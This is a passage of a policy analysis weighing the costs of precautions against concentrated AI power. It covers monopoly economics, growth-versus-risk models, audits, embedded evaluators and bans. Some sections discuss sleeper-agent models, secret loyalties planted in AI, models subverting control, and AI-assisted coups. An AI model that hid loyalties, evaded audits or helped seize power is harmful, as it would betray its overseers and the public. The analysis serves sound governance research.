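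The near-monopoly in the argument would therefore have to be worldwide. If some cheap weapon really can devastate civilisation and no defence works against it, a worldwide near-monopoly might provide protection that nothing else could, and spreading AI would give up a great deal. A monopoly within one country provides much less protection. It might delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months, and it would remove a few domestic developers who might make a mistake.

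### Agreement among independent developers

Separate developers could provide some of the same protection by agreeing on limits. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies set successive limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to define the limits. Four days later, Kaplan replied for Anthropic with the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

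The quick reply suggests that competitors are willing to talk. But perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is a poor guide to misuse, because two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they know about hacking or pathogens. Limits based on direct tests of those abilities would be more useful. AISI and CAISI already run such tests on hacking, and they can test Chinese open-weight models without the Chinese government's permission because anyone can download them. Testing a closed model before its release requires the developer's consent or a law.

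The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has broader membership but weaker terms. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could help defenders, but nothing in the Call would stop a company from publishing a dangerous model.

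Bostrom's history of the Cold War is a reason for pessimism about an agreement on AI. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a grave danger, but decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. An AI agreement would have to work much faster, since open-weight models lag closed ones by months.

But each side has its own reasons to restrict misuse. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious software, and restricting automated tools for finding flaws. InternetUA reports that the proposal cites the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure and the defence industry. If China applied such controls to open-weight models, it could close the route through which attackers now get the most capable ones. Neither China nor the United States would have to merge its developers to impose such controls.

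## Economic gains given up by refusing concentration

Keeping several AI developers could also leave people poorer than having a single large one. Some forecasts of AI's economic benefits are enormous, but most of the gain would come from AI itself, whoever owned it. Precaution gives up only the extra gain from having a single developer. How much that loss matters depends on its size and on how much rich people value becoming richer.

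### The case for a single developer

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of a large general-purpose model into three parts: training the model, adapting it to each use, and producing each answer. Industry spending on computing power for training has roughly tripled every year, and Google's Gemini Ultra used an estimated $130 million of computing power for training in 2023. Adapting the model costs much less, and each answer then costs little to produce. Training costs the same whether the model serves a thousand customers or a billion, so the average cost falls as the number of customers grows.

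Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and $1 to run for each unit of work, and customers want 3 billion units. One developer can supply all of them at an average cost of $2. If three developers each train a similar model and supply a third of the units, the average cost is $4. Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several can, and the usual example is water pipes.

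AI also has economies of scope, because one model can check computer code, plan holidays and give health advice. Brookings' *Market concentration implications of foundation models* adds that being first brings large advantages, and that newcomers struggle to find enough talent, data and computing power. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, a theoretical paper from January 2026, emphasises a feedback loop in which users generate data that improve a model, and the better model attracts more users. According to the paper, the industry tips towards monopoly once this feedback is strong enough compared with the speed at which data go out of date, even if no company behaves unfairly.

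Spending has grown a great deal since Gemini Ultra. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some of this pays for answering customers' questions and so isn't a fixed cost, but few companies can afford even a fraction of it.

The calculation with three developers assumes that they train much the same model. If they try different methods and one finds something the others would have missed, the extra $6 billion has paid for research as well as duplication. A low average cost also does not guarantee customers a low price. A monopolist that spends $2 on a unit of work can charge $5 for it if customers have no other supplier.

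### Competition, prices and access

In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead over every other model. Korinek and Vipra report that by November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons of the two best models, users would have preferred the top model's answers only about 55 percent of the time. The AI company xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding.

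When products are this similar, customers can easily switch, so companies undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of running the model. OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 percent in less than 20 months, and Meta gave its models away. The most efficient price for an existing model is zero, because one person's copy takes nothing from anyone else, but somebody still has to pay for training.

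This is also why fierce competition may not last. If the three developers in the example sell at $1, none recovers its $3 billion, and two may eventually give up or merge. Korinek and Vipra therefore think the market could become more concentrated. Spending was already concentrated at the end of 2023, when 69 percent of the money customers spent on generative AI went to products based on OpenAI's models, including Microsoft's. But the best models were close substitutes by late 2024, and two years later the leading American developers were still within a few months of one another.

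A country can get most of the benefit of competition with only a few developers. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a standard model in which market power equals one divided by the number of equal firms. A monopoly scores 1, three firms score 0.33, ten score 0.1 and 25 score 0.04. Going from one developer to three therefore removes two-thirds of a monopoly's market power, while going from ten to 25 removes only another 6%. The paper also notes that a monopoly's large profits make it easier to finance payments to the public through taxes. This works only if the government can make the monopoly pay those taxes.

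The number of firms in a market is a crude measure of competition. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a market can become concentrated because efficient firms win customers, not because competition has weakened. Three AI companies might compete hard or quietly avoid a price war.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by about 75-fold a year, and slow to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman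 and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology remove it.

If keeping several developers doubled the cost of AI, as in the example, and prices fell 13-fold a year, AI would reach any given price about three months later than under a monopoly. At the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year, the delay would be about five months. Few users would notice delays this short.

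The figures do not prove that competition caused the fall, since a monopolist's engineers would also have found savings. They may also exaggerate the fall, because benchmark questions are easier to price than real work, which involves retries and human checking. In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr asks how much of the fall reflects investors covering AI companies' losses. Other estimates vary with the test used. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites falls of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

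Price also matters less if only one large project could develop the most valuable abilities soon. Pooling the American developers' chips might advance the largest project by about a year. If AI raised incomes by 10 percent a year, a one-year delay would leave a country about a tenth poorer at any given time. This is a rough guess, and the loss would be larger if a breakthrough needed one enormous system.

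### How much extra income is worth

Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for the growth that AI could bring. He multiplies the wellbeing people would enjoy if all went well by the chance of surviving to enjoy it, and compares the result with their wellbeing without the technology. His method can be adapted to the risk of entrenchment.

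Jones measures wellbeing with a formula that economists often use:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here *c* is what an average person consumes, with today's American level set at 1. The parameter γ (gamma) determines how fast extra income loses value. The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead, which counts as zero wellbeing. Jones sets ū from the value people place on their lives. Americans behave as if a year of life were worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average yearly consumption of $40,000, so present wellbeing is 6.

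When γ is 1, the formula becomes 6 + ln *c*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of income then adds the same 0.69 to wellbeing, however rich people already are. When γ is 2, the formula is 7 − 1/*c*. Doubling *c* from 1 to 2 adds 0.5, and all later growth can add only another 0.5, because wellbeing never exceeds 7. Hubin's objection to maximin was that gains above the minimum are unimportant only if each increase is worth at least as much as all later ones combined. When γ is 2, every doubling meets this condition, so anyone who accepts the formula with that value has a reason to care little about becoming extremely rich.

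In Jones's simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. Using AI is worth the risk until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. Beyond that point, a 1 percent chance of losing everything outweighs 10 percent more consumption. If γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 1, people should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, 57 percent richer, having run a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they should not start at either value of γ.

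A more detailed model treats the risk as a one-time gamble and compares AI with ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting. In the columns with longer lives, AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth and longer lives | Unlimited income | Unlimited income and longer lives |
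|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.01** | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| **2** | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| **3** | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 1 or less in the model, it is optimal to accept any risk of extinction short of certainty in return for unlimited income. Jones finds this unappealing, and much of the economic literature assumes a γ above 1. With γ at 2 or 3, unlimited income justifies only a small risk of extinction, but longer life justifies a large one.

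### Ten times as rich or twenty

The following example adapts Jones's formula to concentrated AI. It uses invented incomes and, for now, assigns entrenchment a value of zero, as his model does for extinction.

If wellbeing equals 7 − 1/*c*, unlimited income would raise it from 6 to 7. A gamble on unlimited income breaks even when 7 times the chance of success equals 6, so people should accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of losing everything. Jones's figure is half that, 7.1 percent, because people in his model would grow richer even without AI.

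Suppose that AI in several hands would multiply income by 10 and concentrated AI would multiply it by 20. Wellbeing is 6.9 in the dispersed case and 6.95 in the concentrated one. The extra 0.05 justifies an added risk of up to 0.05 divided by 6.95, or about 0.7 percent. If wellbeing is instead 6 + ln *c*, the two values are about 8.30 and 9.00, and the gain justifies an added risk of up to about 7.7 percent.

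Concentration looks valuable only if it is credited with gains that AI would deliver anyway. Under the formula with a ceiling, going from today's income to ten times as much is worth a risk of about 13 percent. A further tenfold increase, to a hundred times today's income, is worth a risk of only 0.7 percent.

Doubling income is also a generous assumption. If concentration only put a country a year ahead and made it 11 times as rich instead of 10, the added risk worth accepting would fall to about 0.1 percent with the ceiling and about 1.1 percent without it.

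Poor people have more to gain. Someone who consumes a quarter of the American average starts with a wellbeing of 3. Multiplying that income by 10 raises it to 6.6 and multiplying it by 20 raises it to 6.8, so the additional gain is worth a risk of about 2.9 percent. Jones likewise notes that people in poor countries should be more willing to gamble than people in rich ones. However, this assumes they receive their share, and an AI monopoly in another country may not feel obliged to give it to them.

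These thresholds make the argument for precaution depend less on unknown probabilities. A defender of precaution who accepts the ceiling has to argue only that concentrating AI makes entrenchment at least 0.7 percentage points more likely, which doesn't require a precise estimate of the risk. An increase of that size is easy to believe of a project that would put the strongest AI under one person's command, but less so of a merger under strict oversight. A defender who values income on the logarithmic scale has to argue for an increase eleven times as large.

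### If life under the regime is still worth living

Most people under a dictatorship would rather be alive than dead, so assigning zero value to life under an entrenched regime probably exaggerates the harm. If that life has some value, the largest risk of entrenchment worth accepting is the extra gain from concentration divided by the difference in value between life with concentrated AI and life under the regime.

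| Wellbeing under the regime | Risk worth accepting, 7 − 1/*c* | Risk worth accepting, 6 + ln *c* |
|---|---|---|
| **−6**, far worse than death | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| **0**, no better than death | 0.7% | 7.7% |
| **3**, half as good as life today | 1.3% | 11.6% |
| **6**, as good as life today | 5.3% | 23.1% |

A milder regime therefore makes the gamble more attractive. Under the formula with a ceiling, the risk worth accepting rises steeply once life under the regime is nearly as good as life with dispersed AI. If an entrenched ruler shares the wealth and everyone consumes 20 times as much as today, their wellbeing is 6.95, the same as it would have been without the ruler, so the calculation includes no loss from entrenchment.

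A formula in which wellbeing depends only on consumption leaves out the right to vote, speak or leave the country. It also leaves out the effect of knowing that the next ruler might be cruel and nobody could do anything about it. Someone who considers entrenchment unacceptable has to give life under it a low value for these reasons. Economics cannot determine that value, so two people who agree about every income figure can still disagree about whether to risk entrenchment, because one of them minds having to obey more than the other does.

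### Lives lost to delay

Longer life is by far the strongest reason to think that refusing concentration could be a large loss. Another healthy decade would matter much more to a billionaire than another million dollars. Jones explains the high figures in his table by noting that longer lives and the risk of extinction are "in the same units". Both change how long people live, so the benefit does not shrink as extra money becomes less valuable to people who are already rich.

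Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this argument furthest. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. Superintelligence might cure these conditions and restore old people to youthful health. If everyone then had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Without such medicine, people alive today can expect to live another 40 years on average. Bostrom therefore calculates that launching superintelligence immediately would lengthen their lives on average unless the chance of it killing everyone exceeded 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would be about 33 percent.

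People may value a distant century less than the next decade, so Bostrom discounts future years and also assumes that each additional year of healthy life is worth less than the one before. For the second adjustment he uses a γ of 0.26, a typical figure in health economics. With this value, doubling someone's remaining healthy life raises its value by about two-thirds. With Jones's γ of 2, doubling an average American's income raises wellbeing by about a twelfth.

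Bostrom argues that if safety work is steadily reducing the risk, a delay can save more lives than are lost by waiting. In his models, the best delay is usually months or a few years. He favours moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before using it widely, because researchers can learn most about a system's dangers when they have the system itself. A summary and extension of Jones's *The AI Dilemma* also examines pauses, and its corrected calculations, posted in August 2025, support one under some assumptions.

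Jones and Bostrom both compare having AI with not having it. The relevant comparison for concentration is between getting the medicine from one developer and getting it later from several. Suppose both arrangements would halve the death rate and incomes would grow equally fast under either. In Jones's model with γ at 2, avoiding a one-year delay would justify accepting about 0.5 percent of added entrenchment risk, because an extra 0.5 percent of people die during that year. Avoiding a ten-year delay would justify accepting about 4.6 percent. These figures again treat entrenchment as no better than death, and would be higher if it were less bad.

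Delaying such medicine by one year would thus lose nearly as much as being ten times as rich instead of twenty times. If the medicine could prevent almost every death, about 0.75 percent of the world's population would die because of a year's delay. Anyone who expects concentration to bring such cures five or ten years sooner has a serious argument, and it would be wrong to reply that decision-makers should care little about the loss, because those who died waiting would have lost everything. The cost condition would therefore fail on almost any reading that counts their deaths.

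It is much less clear that concentration would bring cures sooner. Even an excellent drug design takes years to test for safety and effectiveness, and Bostrom himself expects clinical trials and the slow adoption of new treatments to hold back gains from AI that falls short of superintelligence. Several developers may also pursue more ideas than one would, and a single project founded for national security might put weapons ahead of medicine. Keeping developers separate would delay cures by years only if those cures depended on an ability unique to very large systems, and there is no direct evidence of that so far.

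The benefits also have to reach people. Whoever controlled the only system able to produce a cure for ageing could withhold it from opponents, which would give them more power over those opponents than a secret police force would. The ruler could also take the cure. Many dictatorships have ended only when the dictator died, so a medicine that let a dictator live for 1,400 years would make entrenchment both more likely and longer.

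Häggström's *Full speed ahead* calls Bostrom's case for moving fast "abhorrent" in present circumstances. One objection is that Bostrom counts only people already alive. A reply in the forum discussion of the paper points out that governments give little weight to people who might exist in future millennia, and often not much to foreigners alive today. That is true of governments, but counting only the living leaves out much of what is wrong with entrenchment. If a regime lasts for centuries, most of the people it harms are not yet born when it begins, whereas most of those who die waiting for a cure are alive now. Leaving out future people therefore favours speed over precaution. Bostrom acknowledges in a note introducing the forum version that an overall judgement would have to consider other important factors, including the risk to humanity's long-term future.

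Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. An exemption for national security might push AI work into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. Enforcing a pause might also require a powerful control apparatus. Supporters of precaution should take both risks seriously. Keeping several developers avoids these dangers better than a general halt, because it lets civilian work continue.

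### Adopting AI more slowly

A precaution against concentration may also slow the use of AI, for example by requiring audits before a ministry or bank can install a new system. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) shows that the loss from such delays is not always larger when the technology is more productive, contrary to the usual assumption.

One economic model describes an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology that is more productive but might prove harmful. Society learns about the danger over time. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and, typically, faster later. Waiting is particularly valuable if people cannot easily abandon the technology once they depend on it. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress makes slower adoption better, because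 higher productivity also increases the harm from a mistake.

Unregulated companies adopt AI too fast, since others bear part of the damage. A uniform rule for all sectors helps but usually doesn't produce the best result. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the most promising combination is a tax on machine learning and restrictions on its use in particular sectors. Applied to entrenchment, that would mean letting hospitals and farms adopt AI early while moving cautiously in the police, the army and the senior civil service. The country would give up little income, since most production happens outside those institutions.

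The model supports learning before committing, which weakens the assumption that every year of slower adoption is pure loss. It does not show that several developers are better than one, because a single developer could in principle also go slowly.

The economist Joshua Gans argues that making companies liable for harm after it happens often works better than restricting them in advance, partly because regulators know more by then. This is sensible for faulty medical advice or a biased hiring system, and it would let useful products reach people sooner. But liability fails for entrenchment because no court could make an irremovable ruler pay damages.

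### Growth under democracy and dictatorship

Concentration might also reduce income, if it leads to a regime that manages the economy badly. The best-known study of political regimes and growth finds that dictatorship hurts growth. Dictators sometimes claim, however, that they can make hard decisions faster than elected governments, and China's long boom has persuaded many people that this helps growth.

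Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They counted a country as democratic only if several sources agreed, and identified 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because countries tend to become democratic after a fall in income. The study therefore used three methods:

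- One compared countries while allowing for their lasting differences and recent economic history. Income per person was about 20 percent higher 25 years after a lasting transition than it would otherwise have been.
- Another used past income to estimate how likely each country was to become democratic, and adjusted the comparison accordingly. The gain was between 20 and 25 percent.
- The last used the fact that democracy spreads in regional waves. A country is more likely to change when neighbours with a similar political history do so, whatever its own economic prospects. In the preferred version, the gain was about 25 percent.

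The methods rely on different assumptions, so their agreement is reassuring. Eberhardt found, in a comment on *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, that leaving out a few observations could change the results considerably. When he let the effect differ between countries, he still found a lasting benefit from democracy, but about half as large. A gain of 10 to 20 percent over 25 years is roughly 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points of growth a year.

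An effect of this size could cancel a modest gain from concentration. Suppose concentrated AI would make a country 5 percent richer than dispersed AI would, but entrenchment would remove democracy's 20 percent income advantage. Concentration would then lower expected income if the chance of entrenchment exceeded about 29 percent. But if concentration would double income, the country would be much richer even under an entrenched regime, so the study is not an economic argument against concentration for someone who expects a gain that large.

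The dictatorships in the study also differed from an entrenched one run with AI, because they needed workers and taxpayers and many of them fell. Acemoglu and colleagues found signs that democracies grow faster because they invest more, carry out economic reforms, provide better schooling and health care, and suffer less unrest. An AI-run economy might grow without educated or healthy workers, and surveillance might suppress the unrest. National income could then rise quickly under a dictator who had no economic reason to spend any of it on the population.

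## Cheap and expensive precautions compared

Auditing an AI system might delay a product by a few weeks, while banning the most advanced AI might delay a cure for ageing by decades. Decision-makers can reasonably care little about the first delay and a great deal about the second, so we have to judge separately whether each precaution gives up too much. A precaution that gives up little is still only worth taking if it adds some protection.

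The table gives rough judgements on eight measures.

| Precaution | What it gives up | How much | Can people recover the loss? | Protection it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules for legitimate use** | Lawful tasks that AI wrongly refuses | Little | Usually, by correcting the rule or the model | Little on paper, more if built into the models |
| **Audits for secret loyalties** | Money and some weeks of delay | Little, unless a rival is close behind | Usually | Moderate, since audits can miss a hidden loyalty |
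| **Outside evaluators inside AI companies** | Money and some secrecy | About $200 million a year for Anthropic | The money, but not leaked secrets | Moderate, while the company cooperates |
| **Sharing capabilities with several bodies** | Some security against theft and misuse | Little if the bodies are few and careful | Not after a leak | Large against exclusive access |
| **Several suppliers** | Money and some convenience | Little while suppliers are about equally good | Yes | Large against one disloyal supplier |
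| **Public ownership** | Competition and new ideas | Unknown, and more if the state runs the companies | Slowly | Large against company leaders, possibly negative against a head of government |
| **Ban on any national project** | Pooled chips and perhaps better security | About a year's growth in computing power | The chips, but perhaps not a lost lead | Large while several strong developers remain |
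| **Ban on superintelligence** | Possible cures and great wealth | Potentially enormous | Later generations can, but people who die waiting cannot | Large if worldwide, small if rivals ignore it |

### Rules, audits, sharing and several suppliers

The first, second, fourth and fifth rows come from *AI-Enabled Coups*. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to forbid their models to help with a coup, both in the specifications for how the models should behave and in contracts with governments. They also want governments to adopt rules, for example that official AI systems cannot serve a political party and that no single person can direct enough military AI to seize power.

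A law-abiding government has no use for a coup, so rules against AI models assisting one give up nothing legitimate unless a model misjudges the situation. Suppose armed men are inside a parliament and the president orders drones to surround the building. The president may be ending a coup or starting one, and the order would be the same in either case. A rule could require a court or the leaders of the legislature to confirm such an order. That might delay the response by an hour when an hour matters a great deal, but the situation is rare.

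Someone who is already breaking the constitution will not obey a company's terms of service. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore have more confidence in terms that the technology itself enforces, which no leader can remove alone. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar also describes a head of state who gets government AI trained to be personally loyal and later cancels an election. A rule against helping with coups would have to be in the models before the cancellation.

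An audit for secret loyalties examines the model, its training data and the code that trained it. Researchers have built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aims until they can act on them, so the danger is technically plausible. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect such loyalties to be very hard to detect, especially if the developer is far ahead of the people checking its work. But even an unreliable audit can deter a plotter. If three independent auditors each had a 40 percent chance of finding a hidden loyalty, at least one would find it about 78 percent of the time. The chance would be lower if they used the same methods and missed the same things.

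A three-week audit would also use up nearly a quarter of a three-month lead. Domestic competitors under the same rule would lose the same three weeks, but a foreign rival would not. Much of the audit could take place during the developer's own tests, which would shorten the delay.

Sharing capabilities means giving bodies such as the legislature, the courts and independent auditors AI as good as the executive's. A legislature with an equally strong model could notice a legal loophole before a president used it. If these bodies run the model on the developer's computers, the developer can watch for misuse and cut off a careless user, but a developer plotting a coup could also cut off the legislature. Giving the legislature its own copy removes that danger but adds another place from which the model could be stolen. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos is a precedent for selective sharing,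 although *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* points out that it also concentrated the decision about who gets access.

Buying military AI from several suppliers prevents one hidden loyalty from reaching the whole force. If each supplier has an independent 2 percent chance of selling systems with a hidden loyalty, a force with one supplier has a 2 percent chance of being entirely disloyal. If three suppliers each provide a third of the force, the chance that some part is disloyal rises to about 6 percent, but the chance that all of it is falls to one in 125,000. This is safer only if the loyal part can step in. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

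Armies fight worse when a ruler divides them into rival organisations, but one army can use three companies' drones under a single command. The army would have to pay to make the drones work together and might sometimes use the second-best model. The loss is small at present, because the leading American developers are months apart in capability and the Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI within hours of breaking with Anthropic.

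### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing a finished model is not enough, because companies may use a model internally long before its release and because the danger depends partly on their procedures. Both points apply here, since an executive could plant a secret loyalty during training and use the model without selling it.

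In October, Anthropic began giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Anthropic can require redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them.

Those redactions can be extensive. In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that these redactions were made. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a reasonable commercial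 motive, and some of the information might also help China. But outsiders need this kind of evidence to tell whether one company is pulling ahead of the rest, and that company can withhold it.

METR can still contradict Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

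OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company with limited access, and in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) Apollo calls its right to explain those limits publicly essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.

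Safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the programme falls far short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but welcomes the pilots because the partners are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

All this is cheap for companies of this size. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, or about half a percent of its spending on computing and infrastructure at its third-quarter 2026 rate. A loss of that size meets the cost condition on every reading.

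The protection is less certain because Anthropic is paying its own evaluator, Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its employees have social ties to the people they evaluate, and it has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges is right about the authority, since Anthropic can end METR's access, while a bank cannot send a government supervisor away. But people would notice if METR lost its access, so even evaluators with no power to stop anything can give a warning. A law could require companies to admit evaluators and pay for them through a common levy, at little extra cost.

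The evaluators' instructions matter as well. Apollo will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. But a secretly loyal model would be doing what somebody at the developer wanted, so to catch it, evaluators would also have to examine what senior executives do with the company's models.

### What cheap measures might achieve together

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much precautions reduce the danger when they require giving up little. The paper reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. All three rounds were completed by 214 people.

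The experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once assuming that nobody would add new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that organisations and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

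| | Chance of catastrophic harm, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| **Power centralisation** | 18.0% | 11% |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 21.0% | 12% |
| **Dangerous AI capabilities** | 21.5% | 12% |
| **Competition between developers or states** | 16.6% | 7% |

On these averages, pragmatic measures cut the risk from power centralisation by about two-fifths, to 11 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the risk without them runs from 12.1 to 24.8 percent. If the figures are roughly right, pragmatic measures are well worth taking, but the remaining risk might justify more demanding ones.

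However, the 18 percent covers more than entrenchment, because Saeri and colleagues defined power centralisation to include inequality and an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. An expert could have been thinking of a monopoly that did $100 billion of economic damage while voters could still remove the government. The experts may also have been too pessimistic. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

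The second column has a different weakness. The experts had to assume that the measures would be cost-effective, so their answers cannot show that such measures exist. Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different ones. They also did not ask which measures would work or what each would cost. The experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, particularly for risks without historical precedents, such as power centralisation. The survey therefore does not refute the premise that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of entrenchment.

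### Public ownership

Rules and evaluators leave the strongest AI in private hands, which the journalist Spencer Ackerman finds intolerable. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and considers the "tech oligarchs" who control it thoroughly untrustworthy. He attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports. As he describes it, regulators would block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. He also complains that the public cannot see inside the companies, and so cannot tell whether their warnings about AI are sincere or meant to attract investors.

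In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies, and "soft" forms, such as buying shares or taking part of the profits. His targets include Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the government to own half of each large AI company, and reported talks between the Trump administration and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Thierer argues that competition reveals which ideas work, whereas under government ownership officials would have to choose which firms and technical methods to support. He would address concerns about AI through broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulations.

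Thierer's argument is strong against a government that runs the companies itself but much weaker against one that owns non-voting shares, since managers could go on competing as before. Non-voting shares would spread the profits more widely but would hardly protect anyone from a coup. Voting control would give one government power over every major developer, even if the companies kept separate names and offices. Neither writer estimates how much income or security the country would give up.

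How much public ownership protects people depends on whom they have most reason to fear. In nonplus's rough forecast, routes that involve only a company's leader account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points of risk. Suppose public ownership eliminated those 8 points. It would still make people less safe if it increased the other 15 by more than about half, which is easy to imagine if the president appointed the managers. An owner independent of the president, with a board chosen by several branches of government, would be a better answer to Ackerman's complaint. If the policy failed, the government could sell its shares, but rebuilding competition might take years.

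### Bans on a national project and on superintelligence

The United States has no national AI project, so banning one would change nothing at first. The country would give up the option of a merger, which Berg and Ho's estimate suggests is worth about a year's growth in the largest project's computing power. It might also give up some protection against theft. Forethought suspects that a single project's better security would do more to stop criminals and smaller states than China, which has more resources. The largest loss from a ban might therefore be protection against misuse.

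Congress could repeal the ban in a day, but that would not restore a lead lost while the ban was in force. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar instead recommend avoiding a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and building safeguards against a coup into any plan for one. This approach gives up less security than a ban, but an ambitious president could declare the project necessary.

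A ban on superintelligence gives up far more than competition among several developers does. Competition may bring people a new medicine later than one large project would, but under a ban they would never get a medicine that only superintelligence could discover. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all deaths, each year of the ban would leave up to 62 million people to die who could have been saved. Nobody knows whether it could, and less powerful AI would remain legal and might find many of the same cures. But if superintelligence could deliver even a modest part of this benefit, decision-makers cannot say that they care little about losing it.

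Such a ban might also fail. The systems in Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's scenarios need only surpass the best human experts, so a law that prohibited only AI far beyond human ability could leave them legal. If only one country adopted the ban, its rivals could continue developing the banned AI. A worldwide ban would need an enforcement body powerful enough to be dangerous itself.

Many people who want to stop superintelligence fear extinction rather than entrenchment. Ackerman cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. For anyone who accepts that figure, extinction is a much better reason to support a ban than entrenchment, which adds only a little to the case.

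### Concentration with checks

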